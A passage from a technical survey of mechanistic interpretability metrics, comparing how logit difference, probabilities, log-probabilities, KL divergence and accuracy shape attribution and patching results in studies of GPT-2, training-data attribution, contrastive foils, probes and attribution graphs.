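| Probability | −0.025 | −0.295 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

A has a larger true effect than B under all three metrics, but the first-order scores for log-probability and probability make B look five to eight times as important as A. The prompt on which the model is unsure dominates the average.

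Part of this weighting comes from the metric rather than the gradient. For example, if removing A lowered the logit difference by 3 instead of 5, its true average effect on the log-probability would be −0.087, and exact patching would also rank B first. A researcher who wants every prompt to count equally per unit of log-odds can divide each prompt's first-order log-probability scores by $1-q_c$ before averaging. This converts them to log-odds scores without another backward pass or a foil.

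### Evidence from training-data attribution

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of the confidence factor most directly, in their experiments on scoring training documents. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, each with its own confidence factor, so tokens have the same role here as prompts do in circuit discovery.

Yu and colleagues taught the model two kinds of invented facts. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up token. In the other, a rule sends objects to one of two queues depending on a single property. The test questions used a format that never appeared in the documents about those facts. They changed the loss only for the documents. The question has a single answer token, so its confidence factor would multiply all the document scores equally.

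The table shows the share of the right documents that each of two methods recovered, averaged over several settings for the number of documents per fact. Grad-Dot is the plain dot product of gradients. EK-FAC also adjusts for the curvature of the training loss, and its curvature estimate stayed the same when the loss changed. The distractors are short documents that copy the question's format but describe another function.

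| Task and way of combining tokens | Grad-Dot, cross-entropy | Grad-Dot, log-odds | EK-FAC, cross-entropy | EK-FAC, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, average | 7% | 99% | 59% | 100% |
| Functions with distractors, average | 0% | 5% | 6% | 18% |
| Functions with distractors, sum | 6% | 85% | 44% | 99% |
| Queue rules, average | 4% | 22% | 19% | 48% |

Changing the loss helped in every row, but not always enough. The distractors are only about 12 tokens long and the real documents have over 200, so dividing by length favours the distractors under either loss. The queue rules also remained difficult, but a simple word-matching search recovered all of their documents.

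The token scores support the saturation explanation. For one queue-rule document, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of the objects and ranked the document 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the words that state the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

Yu and colleagues also tested the confidence weight separately. TRAK, another method they tested, already uses log-odds gradients but multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. This weight was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, which the model had learned poorly, and 0.007 to 0.009 for the real documents, which it had memorised. With the weight, TRAK ranked a distractor first for every question. Applying the weight to the other methods' averaged log-odds scores reduced their recall to 2% or less in the task with distractors.

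In a second test, Yu and colleagues checked whether the highest-ranked documents had taught the model its answers. They used mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and about 1.56 million training examples from an existing benchmark. They removed the 11,522 examples that each method ranked highest for 50 facts, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on those facts fell.

| Method | Drop with the published score | Drop with log-odds |
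|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 points | 40 points |
| EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points |
| Grad-Dot | 7 points | 22 points |

The only change to TRAK was to leave out the confidence weight. Some of the larger drops came from examples that teach a general answer pattern, since accuracy on other facts of the same kind also fell, by 8 to 15 points. Accuracy on the 50 chosen facts still fell about three times as much.

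The gains may be smaller in circuit discovery. A memorised document contains many tokens that the model predicts with a probability close to 1 and others that it predicts poorly, so the weights vary enormously. On a set of prompts where the correct token's probability always lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the weights would differ by a factor of little more than two.

### Ways to avoid saturation

Shi and colleagues argue for using the logit in GAUGE because the gradient of the negative log-likelihood vanishes when the model is already confident. Their experiments compare scoring functions, normalisations and sizes of input piece, but they do not test the logit against the negative log-likelihood.

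The argument is weaker than it looks because GAUGE normalises the scores on four of the six benchmarks. If an input has more than three pieces, GAUGE subtracts the mean of their scores and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying all the scores by $1-q_c$ then changes neither the result nor the ranking, unless the scores are so small that a safeguard against division by zero takes effect. GAUGE uses the raw scores on the other two benchmarks, so the shrinkage would matter there.

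*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that attributing logits located the relevant part of an image better than attributing probabilities, both for plain gradients and for methods that integrate gradients. Saturation would explain this result for plain gradients, but the comparison does not isolate saturation from other differences between logits and probabilities.

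Lerma and Lucas suggest the log-probability as an alternative to logits and probabilities. For a gradient at a single point, this removes the flattening near probability 0 but not near probability 1. Averaging gradients along a path helps more. Suppose there is one rival answer, and the logit difference moves in a straight line from $-d$ on the corrupted prompt to $d$ on the clean one. The log-probability rises by exactly $d$ while the logit difference rises by $2d$, so the log-probability's gradient averages half the logit difference's gradient, however confident the model is. The five points that Hanna and colleagues use in EAP-IG would give a ratio of about 0.40 for $d=6.9$, compared with 0.001 at the clean prompt alone.

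The probability gains less from the path. It can rise by at most 1 in total, so its average factor is below $1/(2d)$, or about 0.07 for $d=6.9$. The average factor also depends on the corrupted prompt. If that prompt only makes the two names equally likely, so that the path runs from 0 to 6.9, the average factor for the log-probability is 0.10 instead of one half.

Another possible remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* mentions it as a partial solution but leaves the attribution of probabilities to future work. With one rival token and a probability of 0.999, dividing the logits by 4 lowers the probability to 0.85 and raises the log-probability factor from 0.001 to 0.038. In a full vocabulary, however, the scaling also moves probability to thousands of tokens the model would almost never output, so the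 scores would partly measure a comparison with those tokens.

### When a low score is the right answer

Saturation is a fault only if the researcher wants to know how the model computes its answer, rather than what a user would notice. Removing a component that adds 2 to the logit difference lowers a probability of 0.999 to 0.993, so a model that samples its answers makes about seven mistakes in a thousand instead of one. The same change lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.12. A user would notice the second drop far more. Probability reflects this, but the logit difference scores the two cases equally. Heimersheim and Nanda also accept that accuracy can be what one ultimately cares about, particularly when testing a finished circuit.

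A component can matter even if removing it alone has little effect on the probability of the correct answer. Suppose that probability is 0.999 and four components each add 2 to the logit difference. Removing any one of them lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, but removing all four lowers it to 0.25. If a researcher discarded all four because of their low individual scores, the model would no longer favor the correct answer.

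The goal of predicting visible behaviour therefore does not justify taking the gradient of a saturated metric. The retraining test measured accuracy, which is close to what users see, and the log-odds scores identified the examples whose removal lowered it most. The removal was a large intervention, and the slope of the loss on tokens the model had already learned gave little information about its effect.

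## Which components does a bounded metric hide?

Exact patching avoids gradient approximation errors, but it cannot move a metric past its bounds. If the correct token has a probability of 0.03 before a patch, no patch can lower that probability by more than 0.03. A component that suppresses the correct token can therefore get a small score even from exact patching, and a better gradient estimate would only reproduce that score.

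### The floor under a probability

Zhang and Nanda encountered this floor when they compared metrics on the IOI task. In corrupted runs of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts, they restored the clean activation of one attention head at a time. Their main corruption replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect.

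The IOI circuit has two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, counting from 0). Wang and colleagues found that each attends to a name and lowers that name's logit. Restoring either head should therefore make "Mary" less likely. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used the logit difference as the metric, but only 10.7 when they used the probability of "Mary".

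The average probability of "Mary" was 0.48 in the clean runs and 0.03 in the corrupted runs. Restoring head 11.10 lowered the corrupted-run probability by 0.022, to about 0.008, roughly a quarter of its starting value. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the lower threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. To cross it, a head had to lower the probability of "Mary" to 0.003 or less.

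Heads that help the right answer have far more room, and their large effects also widen the standard deviation. The softmax formula shows how uneven the scale is. Suppose one head lowers the log-odds of "Mary" by 2 and another raises them by 2:

| Probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run | Effect of the harmful head | Effect of the helpful head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | −0.110 | +0.395 |
| 0.03 | −0.026 | +0.156 |
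| 0.0005 | −0.0004 | +0.0032 |

At 0.03, even this harmful head would have stayed just inside Zhang and Nanda's threshold.

The other two rows also correspond to corruptions they tried. Replacing all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones left "Mary" with a probability of 0.0005. Probability then no longer detected either negative head, but the logit difference still did.

The 0.13 comes from adding random noise to the embedding of the second "John". Swapping the names steers the model toward "John", but noise mostly removes the clue about which name occurs twice. The heads that copy a name to the output then put 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John", compared with 0.58 on "Mary" in clean runs. Because "Mary" kept more probability, the negative heads could reduce it by more, and Zhang and Nanda detected both heads.

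| Corruption | Negative heads found with probability | With KL divergence | With logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 10.7 | both | both |
| Noise on the second "John" | both | both | both |
| Unrelated names in place of "Mary" and the first "John" | neither | neither | both |
| Noise on "Mary" and the first "John" | neither | neither | both |
| Three unrelated names | neither | not tested | both |

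Noise is a poor remedy, though, because it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. It also made head 0.10 look harmful under probability and KL divergence, although other evidence indicates that this head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping names instead and avoiding probability as the metric.

On a single prompt, the floor compresses the harmful effects but keeps their order, so a researcher who ranks the harmful heads separately can still find the strongest ones. A researcher may miss them when applying a single threshold, or a ranking by absolute size, to positive and negative effects together.

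Dividing by the starting probability does not remove the floor either. Zhang and Nanda examined a metric of this kind that Stolfo and colleagues (2023) had used to study arithmetic in the language model GPT-J. It averages the relative rise in the right answer's probability and the relative fall in the wrong answer's. With swapped numbers, the right answer's corrupted probability was usually tiny, so dividing by it produced extremely sharp peaks. In relative terms, the right answer's probability can fall by at most 100% but can rise by far more. On this scale, head 11.10 would score −73%, while a head that raised "Mary" from 0.03 to 0.15 would score +400%. Log-probability has no floor because multiplying and dividing a probability by the same factor change its logarithm by equal and opposite amounts.

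### How the room depends on the patching direction

Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations to corrupted runs. Doing the reverse, by corrupting a negative head in a clean run, should raise the probability of "Mary", which can increase from 0.48 to at most 1. The limits below are for a prompt with their average figures, assuming that "John" has a probability of 0.48 in the corrupted run and 0.03 in the clean one because swapping the names also swaps their roles.

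| Metric | Restoring a negative component in the corrupted run | Corrupting it in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | falls by at most 0.03 | rises by at most 0.52 |
| Probability difference | falls by at most 0.55 | rises by at most 0.55 |
| Log-probability | can fall without limit | rises by at most 0.73 |
| KL divergence | can rise without limit | can only rise, as for a helpful component |
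| Accuracy | no change if "John" already ranks first | no change if "Mary" already ranks first |
| Logit difference | can fall without limit | can rise without limit |

The probability difference has more room to fall in the corrupted run because a patch can lower it by making "John" more likely. In the clean run, the metrics approach their maximum values as the model grows more confident, leaving less room for a patch to raise them.

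### What the hidden heads do

Missing negative heads may matter more if they do something useful for the model. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, if earlier layers complete "All's fair in love and" with "love", the head suppresses "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

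On IOI prompts the copied name is the right answer, so the same mechanism works against it. Across ordinary text, the mechanism lowers the model's loss and improves its calibration. A list of components that omits head 10.7 would therefore miss a mechanism that GPT-2 small uses widely, and would also give a misleading picture of redundancy. When McDougall and colleagues disabled the three main heads that copy the right name, 39% of the later heads' compensation came from the two negative heads having less to suppress.

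To measure how much of head 10.7's behaviour they had explained, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The resulting KL divergence from the original output was 76.9% smaller than when they replaced the head's direct output with its average, so they credit copy suppression with 76.9% of the head's effect. KL suits this purpose because ordinary text has no fixed foil, and because they wanted to know how much of the effect remained rather than which answer it favoured.

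### Distance without direction

KL scores in Zhang and Nanda's experiments are signed. Each score is the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run minus the patched run's, so a positive score means the patch brought the output closer to the clean output. Negative heads got negative scores because restoring them moved the output further away.

This sign disappears when one patches the clean run, where KL gives helpful and harmful components the same sign.

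The edge-deleting search ACDC starts from the clean run and scores each deletion by KL divergence. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports one IOI circuit with nine heads, all from the known circuit, but neither negative head is included. Both appeared only when the threshold was about 14 times lower, and the search then kept 443 edges, including edges to several heads that the original IOI study had not identified. A search that maximised the logit difference did not find the negative heads at any threshold. The search rule causes this, not a bound, because deleting a harmful edge raises the logit difference, which the algorithm counts as an improvement.

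Heimersheim and Nanda point out that KL also tracks variation that the researcher may not care about. KL is not a dependable detector either, since the table of IOI results shows that it missed both negative heads when the corruption changed the two names in the first clause. Zhang and Nanda do not explain why, and the zero bound cannot be the reason, because a divergence that starts above zero can rise or fall. But on the greater-than task, only KL marked head 10.7 as harmful.

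KL divergence has no upper limit, which can also cause problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs (2026)* reports infinite KL values for the small model Pythia-160M because very low probabilities had rounded to zero. The paper reports logit and probability differences instead, although its KL experiments did not lead to qualitatively different conclusions. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits would avoid the zeros.

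### A sharper peak in factual recall

The lower bound also distorts comparisons between helpful components. Meng and colleagues (2022) proposed that language models retrieve a fact about a subject while processing the last token of its name. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the evidence for this depends on the metric. They used 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". At each token position, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. They then added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

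| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise on the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When effects are measured by probability, the last subject token clearly has the largest effect. When they are measured by logit difference, its lead is small if the prompt is corrupted by substituting a different subject, and the middle tokens have a larger total effect if the prompt is corrupted with noise. Probability also favoured the last subject token in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

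The flat part of the probability curve can produce such a contrast. GPT-2 XL has an average logit difference of 6.85 on these prompts, so exchanging the subjects changes it to about −6.85. If only two answers are possible, a patch that then raises the logit difference by 3 increases the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.021, while one that raises it by 6 increases the probability to 0.299. The second effect is twice as large in logit difference but 15 times as large in probability. A few strong patches can therefore dominate a probability plot, even if many weaker ones together raise the logit difference as much.

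### Metrics that count only crossings

Accuracy and rank are even coarser, since they change only when one token overtakes another. Suppose a corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.56, and three components would each add 1.5 if restored. Restoring any one of them leaves the wrong name ahead, so all three get an accuracy score of 0. If two are already restored, restoring the third raises the logit difference from −0.56 to 0.94, and the whole change in accuracy is attributed to that component. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both outcomes for researchers who are still looking for components.

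Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, measured the same patches with a continuous and a discrete metric. They patched between IOI sentences that differ only in whether "Mary" or "John" comes first. Some patches replaced only an activation's component along one direction, which they had trained to make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". Their continuous metric was the fractional fall in the logit difference, where 0% means no change and 100% means the model no longer prefers either name. The discrete metric, interchange accuracy, was the share of patches after which the model predicted "John".

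| What the patch replaces, in layer 8 | Average fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The second row shows the largest disagreement. On a prompt with a logit difference of 3.5, a 46.7% fall still leaves 1.9 in favour of "Mary", so the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer the continuous metric because several components often carry the same signal. They argue that a component that consistently removes half the logit difference is important, since three like it would reliably change the answer.

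Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend interchange accuracy in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The metric measures how often a simple causal model correctly predicts what the network will do under interventions. They interpret an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, because GPT-2 solves the task itself 91.6% of the time and their earlier work on another model reached about 85%.

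The two metrics suit different questions here. Wu and colleagues are looking for a direction that controls the answer by itself, and a low interchange accuracy is good evidence that this one does not. But a component that supplies half of the required change could also score close to zero, so a low score is poor evidence that a component contributes nothing.

A large continuous effect does not prove that a mechanism is real either. Makelov and colleagues regard the direction in the second row as an illusion, because patching it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use. They infer this from the other patches, since replacing the whole MLP activation does not push the model towards "John", and most of the effect disappears once they remove the part of the direction that cannot reach the output.

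*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching (2025)* reports both kinds of metric. It records whether a patch gives the correct option the highest logit of the four options, and how far that logit moves relative to the average of all four. The second metric can detect a component that lowers the wrong options' logits even when the top answer stays the same.

### The case for probabilities

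A metric that reveals more components is not necessarily more accurate. The recent textbook *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* repeats the common advice that a logit difference is often more informative than the raw probability of one token, but one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments is a possible exception. They patched a small model that completes Python documentation and compared the three metrics on 200 prompts with a replaced variable name. The logit difference marked seven heads, three of which earlier manual work had placed in the circuit. KL marked three heads, two of them in the circuit, and probability marked two, both in the circuit. The manual circuit may be incomplete, but on this task probability was the only metric that marked no heads outside it.

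Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) make a more general argument for keeping probabilities in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, which studies how Olmo, Llama and Qwen models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. They accept that logits are better at revealing components that push an answer down, since after the softmax a suppressed token and an ordinary unlikely one both have probabilities near 0. But they argue that probabilities have three advantages. Probabilities indicate how an answer ranks against the whole vocabulary, which determines what the model writes when it always picks the top token. They put models with different logit scales on a common scale from 0 to 1. They also separate a change specific to the answer tokens from one that affects every logit.

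Dividing the logit difference by its gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts it on a common scale, and a change shared by all logits cancels out. But it doesn't show when a third token overtakes both answers, and it can rise just because a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit. The log-probability responds to every competing token and has no lower bound, although it still levels off near a probability of 1.

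The floor probably matters less in Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments than in the search for negative heads. They replaced the output of a whole layer, and in Olmo a patch at layer 24 was enough to change the chosen letter. An effect that large is visible in probabilities as well as logits, and they report both.

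## What does the logit difference miss or wrongly report?

The logit difference has no bounds and does not saturate, and it was the only metric that revealed both suppressing heads under every corruption Zhang and Nanda tried. It also fits the way a transformer builds its output. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write a token's logit as a sum of dot products between its output vector $w_t$ and the vectors $a_i$ that make up the residual stream. The logit difference is then

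$$z_c - z_w = \sum_i a_i \cdot (w_c - w_w),$$

so each component's direct contribution is a single dot product, with a sign. When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

### Contributions that cancel

Any component that raises the logits of both answers equally scores 0, which is right for some questions and wrong for others. Suppose the only plausible next tokens are "Mary", "John" and "the", with logits of 0, 0 and 2 before two components act. One component adds 4 to both names because the sentence calls for a person. The other adds 2 to "Mary" only. The final logits are 6 for "Mary", 4 for "John" and 2 for "the".

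| Metric | Both components | Without the name component | Without the "Mary" component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "the" | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.867 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Log-odds of either name against "the" | 4.13 | 0.13 | 2.69 |

The first row gives the name component no credit, which is correct if the question is why the model writes "Mary" rather than "John", but wrong if the question is why it writes a name at all. Without that component, the model is as likely to write "the" as "Mary". The log-odds in the last row suit the second question because they compare the summed probability of both names with the probability of everything else. The probability of "Mary" cannot distinguish the two components, since removing either one lowers it to the same value.

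The logit difference can be large even when the model is unlikely to write either token. Ferrando and colleagues report that after "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. The logit difference is 3.1, which would give "has" a probability of 96% if those were the only two options. Attributing this difference can show how the model favors the singular verb over the plural, but not why it puts nearly 98% of its probability on other words.

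### The foil sets the question

Switching from foil $w$ to foil $u$ changes a component's score from $v_c - v_w$ to $v_c - v_u$. The change, $v_w - v_u$, doesn't involve the correct token, so a component gets the same score with both foils only if it affects their logits equally.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows that the choice of foil, the alternative token the prediction is compared with, changes which input words get credit. GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without a foil, gradient times input usually gives the most weight to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". When the foil is "crying", the word that favours "barking" is "dog", but when the foil is "walking", it is "stop", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

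Yin and Neubig took frequent words as targets, compared each with 10,000 foils over 500 sentences, and grouped the foils that gave similar explanations. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns. For "man", one group contained inanimate nouns such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". The target "black" had one group of mostly colours and another of words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "American". Foils in the same group test roughly the same distinction, so a researcher can check a result by trying several of them, while a foil from another group tests a different distinction.

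Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive scores identify the words that determine which grammatical form is correct. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Overall, contrastive scores matched these words better than scores without a foil in both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and the gain was usually larger when the word was further from the target. The test favours contrastive scores somewhat, because the foil differs from the target in exactly the feature that these words determine, while scores without a foil also reflect everything else about the target.

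Adding a foil had a smaller effect in their user study. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, in a set of cases where the model was right half the time. Without an explanation, they guessed correctly 61.4% of the time. Adding a foil to the explanation raised the students' accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% for gradient times input, and from 63.1% to 64.6% for a method that erases input words.

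When a different foil yields a different circuit, the model may still be using the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a copying task fixed, varied only how common the copied tokens were, and obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits looked specialised for token frequency, but their edges also worked on tokens of other frequencies, and in models above 70 million parameters a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The study did not vary the foil, but the same check can be done by testing the circuit found with one foil on the comparison that uses the other.

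### Damage that looks like repair

The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit went up or because the wrong answer's logit went down. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this matters most when patching a corrupted run, where the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that only damages the model makes its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and raises the logit difference, so the patch appears to restore the behaviour. They advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately.

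Here is an example of what that check catches. In a corrupted run, "John" has a probability of 97%, "Mary" has 2%, and 10,000 other tokens share the remaining 1% equally. The damage shrinks all the logits by the same factor.

| Logits multiplied by | Logit difference | Log-probability of "Mary" | Log-probability of "John" | Total for other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damage) | −3.88 | −3.91 | −0.03 | 1% |
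| 0.8 | −3.11 | −3.29 | −0.19 | 13% |
| 0.5 | −1.94 | −4.37 | −2.42 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | −9.21 | −9.21 | 99.98% |

If the clean run has a logit difference of +3.88, the last patch gets a normalised recovery of 50%, even though it has destroyed the model's output. The separate log-probabilities show the damage, because both answers have become less likely. They also show the problem with the patch in the third row.

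The second row is harder to distinguish from a real repair, because the damage is mild and "Mary" gains some of the probability that "John" loses. The log-probability avoids this false positive only when the damage is severe enough, although Heimersheim and Nanda classify it as free of the problem. The last column helps, because a patch that restores the right name should move probability from "John" to "Mary" without sending much to unrelated tokens.

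### The final normalisation

The sum of dot products leaves out the final rescaling, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Every component affects that size, so the logit difference is only approximately linear in the components' outputs.

Suppose normalisation only divides the residual stream by its length. Let the stream be a vector $x$ of length 10 whose dot product with the direction $w_c - w_w$ is 40, so the logit difference is $40/10 = 4$. Suppose also that one component's output has length 6 and is at right angles to both that direction and the sum of the other outputs. Its direct contribution is 0, but removing it shortens the stream to $\sqrt{100-36} = 8$, which raises the logit difference to $40/8 = 5$.

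Direct attribution with the divisor held fixed therefore predicts no change in the logit difference. A gradient taken through the normalisation predicts a rise of 1.44, while the true rise is 1. Because the divisor is always positive, rescaling alone cannot change which of the two answers is ahead, but it can still result in credit for a component that adds equally to both answers' logits.

### Refusals and other answers with many wordings

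A pair of tokens works for IOI because each answer is one word, but a model can refuse a request in many ways. Suppose it opens a reply with "I" (as in "I can't") 60% of the time, with "Sorry" 30% of the time, and with "Sure" 10% of the time, and that the first two always lead to a refusal. One patch changes the wording, giving 30% for "I", 60% for "Sorry" and 10% for "Sure". Another patch weakens the refusal, giving 30% for "I", 15% for "Sorry" and 55% for "Sure".

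| Change in the metric | Patch that changes the wording | Patch that weakens refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "I" | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Logit difference, "I" minus "Sure" | −0.69 | −2.40 |
| KL divergence from the original output | +0.21 | +0.45 |
| Log-odds of "I" or "Sorry" against "Sure" | 0 | −2.40 |

Only the log-odds are unaffected by the change of wording. But calculating them requires a list of refusing openings, and refusals that begin differently are missed. They also give the wrong result for a reply that begins with "Sure" and then declines.

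For a longer answer, one can use the log-probability of the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Scoring a whole response can handle names or dates that span several tokens. It still depends on wording, because the model may express the same answer in a sentence the researcher did not score. Tokens the model is unsure of also dominate the gradient, as in the experiments on training documents, and in a long response many of those tokens concern style.

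Subtracting one response's log-probability from another's extends the logit difference to whole sentences. The terms for their shared opening tokens cancel, and the first token that differs contributes an ordinary logit difference. After that, the responses have different contexts, so the effects of components that influence many tokens no longer cancel. Each extra token also adds a negative term, which lowers the longer response's total.

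KL divergence can be computed without choosing a wording for the answer or a foil. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used it in *Circuit Tracing* to check their attribution scores. On 20 prompts, they switched off one feature at a time and measured the KL divergence from the clean output. A feature's total influence in their graph predicted this divergence best, followed by its direct effect on the logit, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. Like other KL scores measured from the clean run, these show how much a feature changes the output but not whether it supports or opposes the answer.

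Over a long text, the divergence between the clean model $P$ and the patched model $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The average is over texts that the clean model would write, and a single fixed response provides one sample from it. Even the full average gives little information about what the patched model would write once it departs from those texts, for instance if its first word commits it to a different answer.

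Another approach divides a long answer into single predictions. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens of a model's written reasoning and turns the results into a graph for each sentence. The graphs omit anything that affects only the unselected tokens.

### Several logits, with the mean subtracted

Ameisen and colleagues' method does not require a foil. They replace the model's MLP layers with a *transcoder*, a network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs from features that are mostly inactive on any given input. Then they draw an *attribution graph*, which connects the prompt's tokens to the active features and those features to the logits of likely next tokens. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

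*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same algorithm and gives the target for each token as its logit minus the mean logit. The algorithm holds the attention patterns and the normalisation divisor fixed, which makes the direct effects exact in the simplified model but leaves out changes in where the heads attend.

This target can miss how the model chooses between likely answers, because a close rival counts no more in the mean than any other token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the component that adds 4 to both names would score almost exactly 4 for "Mary", and the component that selects "Mary" would score 2. A component that lowers "John" by 3 would score 0.00006 for "Mary", although it raises the logit difference by 3.

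Using several target tokens partly solves this problem. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) by default traces the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability. If "John" is among them, the component that lowers its logit has an edge of about −3 to the "John" node. But "John" is unlikely on an average IOI prompt, so it may not be included. The library also accepts other functions of the logits, including a logit difference, but the behaviour must be expressible as one next-token prediction.

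*ADAG* (2026) combines the most likely tokens into one target by summing their logits. If "Mary" and "John" are both in the sum, a component that raises the logit of "Mary" by 1 and lowers that of "John" by 1 scores 0, while one that raises both by 1 scores 2. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would reverse these scores. The sum is therefore useful for studying why the model considers these words at all, but of little use for studying how it chooses between them.

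### Targets inside the model

Sometimes the behaviour under study does not appear in the next token. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that the metric can then be something inside the model, such as a head's attention to a particular name, the activation of a feature, or the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) uses a probe's score as the target of an attribution graph. In its example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and then continues neutrally. The model may correctly predict "removed" as the next word, but a graph for that word may not show how the model recognised the toxicity. The probe score is $\theta \cdot x$, where $x$ is the residual stream at one layer and $\theta$ is the probe's learned direction. Unlike a logit difference, this score needs no answer tokens.

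Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe and one for the next-token logit, then switched off the features that appeared in only one of them. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Only in the probe graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
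| Only in the logit graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the two targets clearly pick out different features, and a researcher using only output logits would have missed the ones that matter for the probe. The difference is less clear for truthfulness, because the features shared by both graphs account for most of the score. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the probe-only features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

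An internal target is defined by a probe or feature, which may not detect the concept it is named after. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was active in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects the kind of text. One of the main features for truthfulness responds to place names, which are common in the truthfulness data set's false statements. A graph for such a probe may accurately trace what the probe responds to without explaining the concept.

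The model may also make little use of what a probe can read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested this with short stories in which the next sentence had to introduce a new animal. A probe on Llama-3 8B's activations at the last prompt token predicted the animal with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer. The paper then replaced that token's activations in all layers with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the output switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and the animal usually stayed the same. Tracing that probe's score would mostly have explained information that had little influence on the story.

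Inactive features can matter too. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what kept those features off, but the graph shows only active features unless the researcher adds others by hand. The target should be the feature's input before its activation function is applied, because that input still varies with every feature that suppresses it. The activation stays at zero while the feature is off, so its gradient is zero. *DifFRACT* (2026) also traces an internal target, in the image generator FLUX, which has no next token to score.

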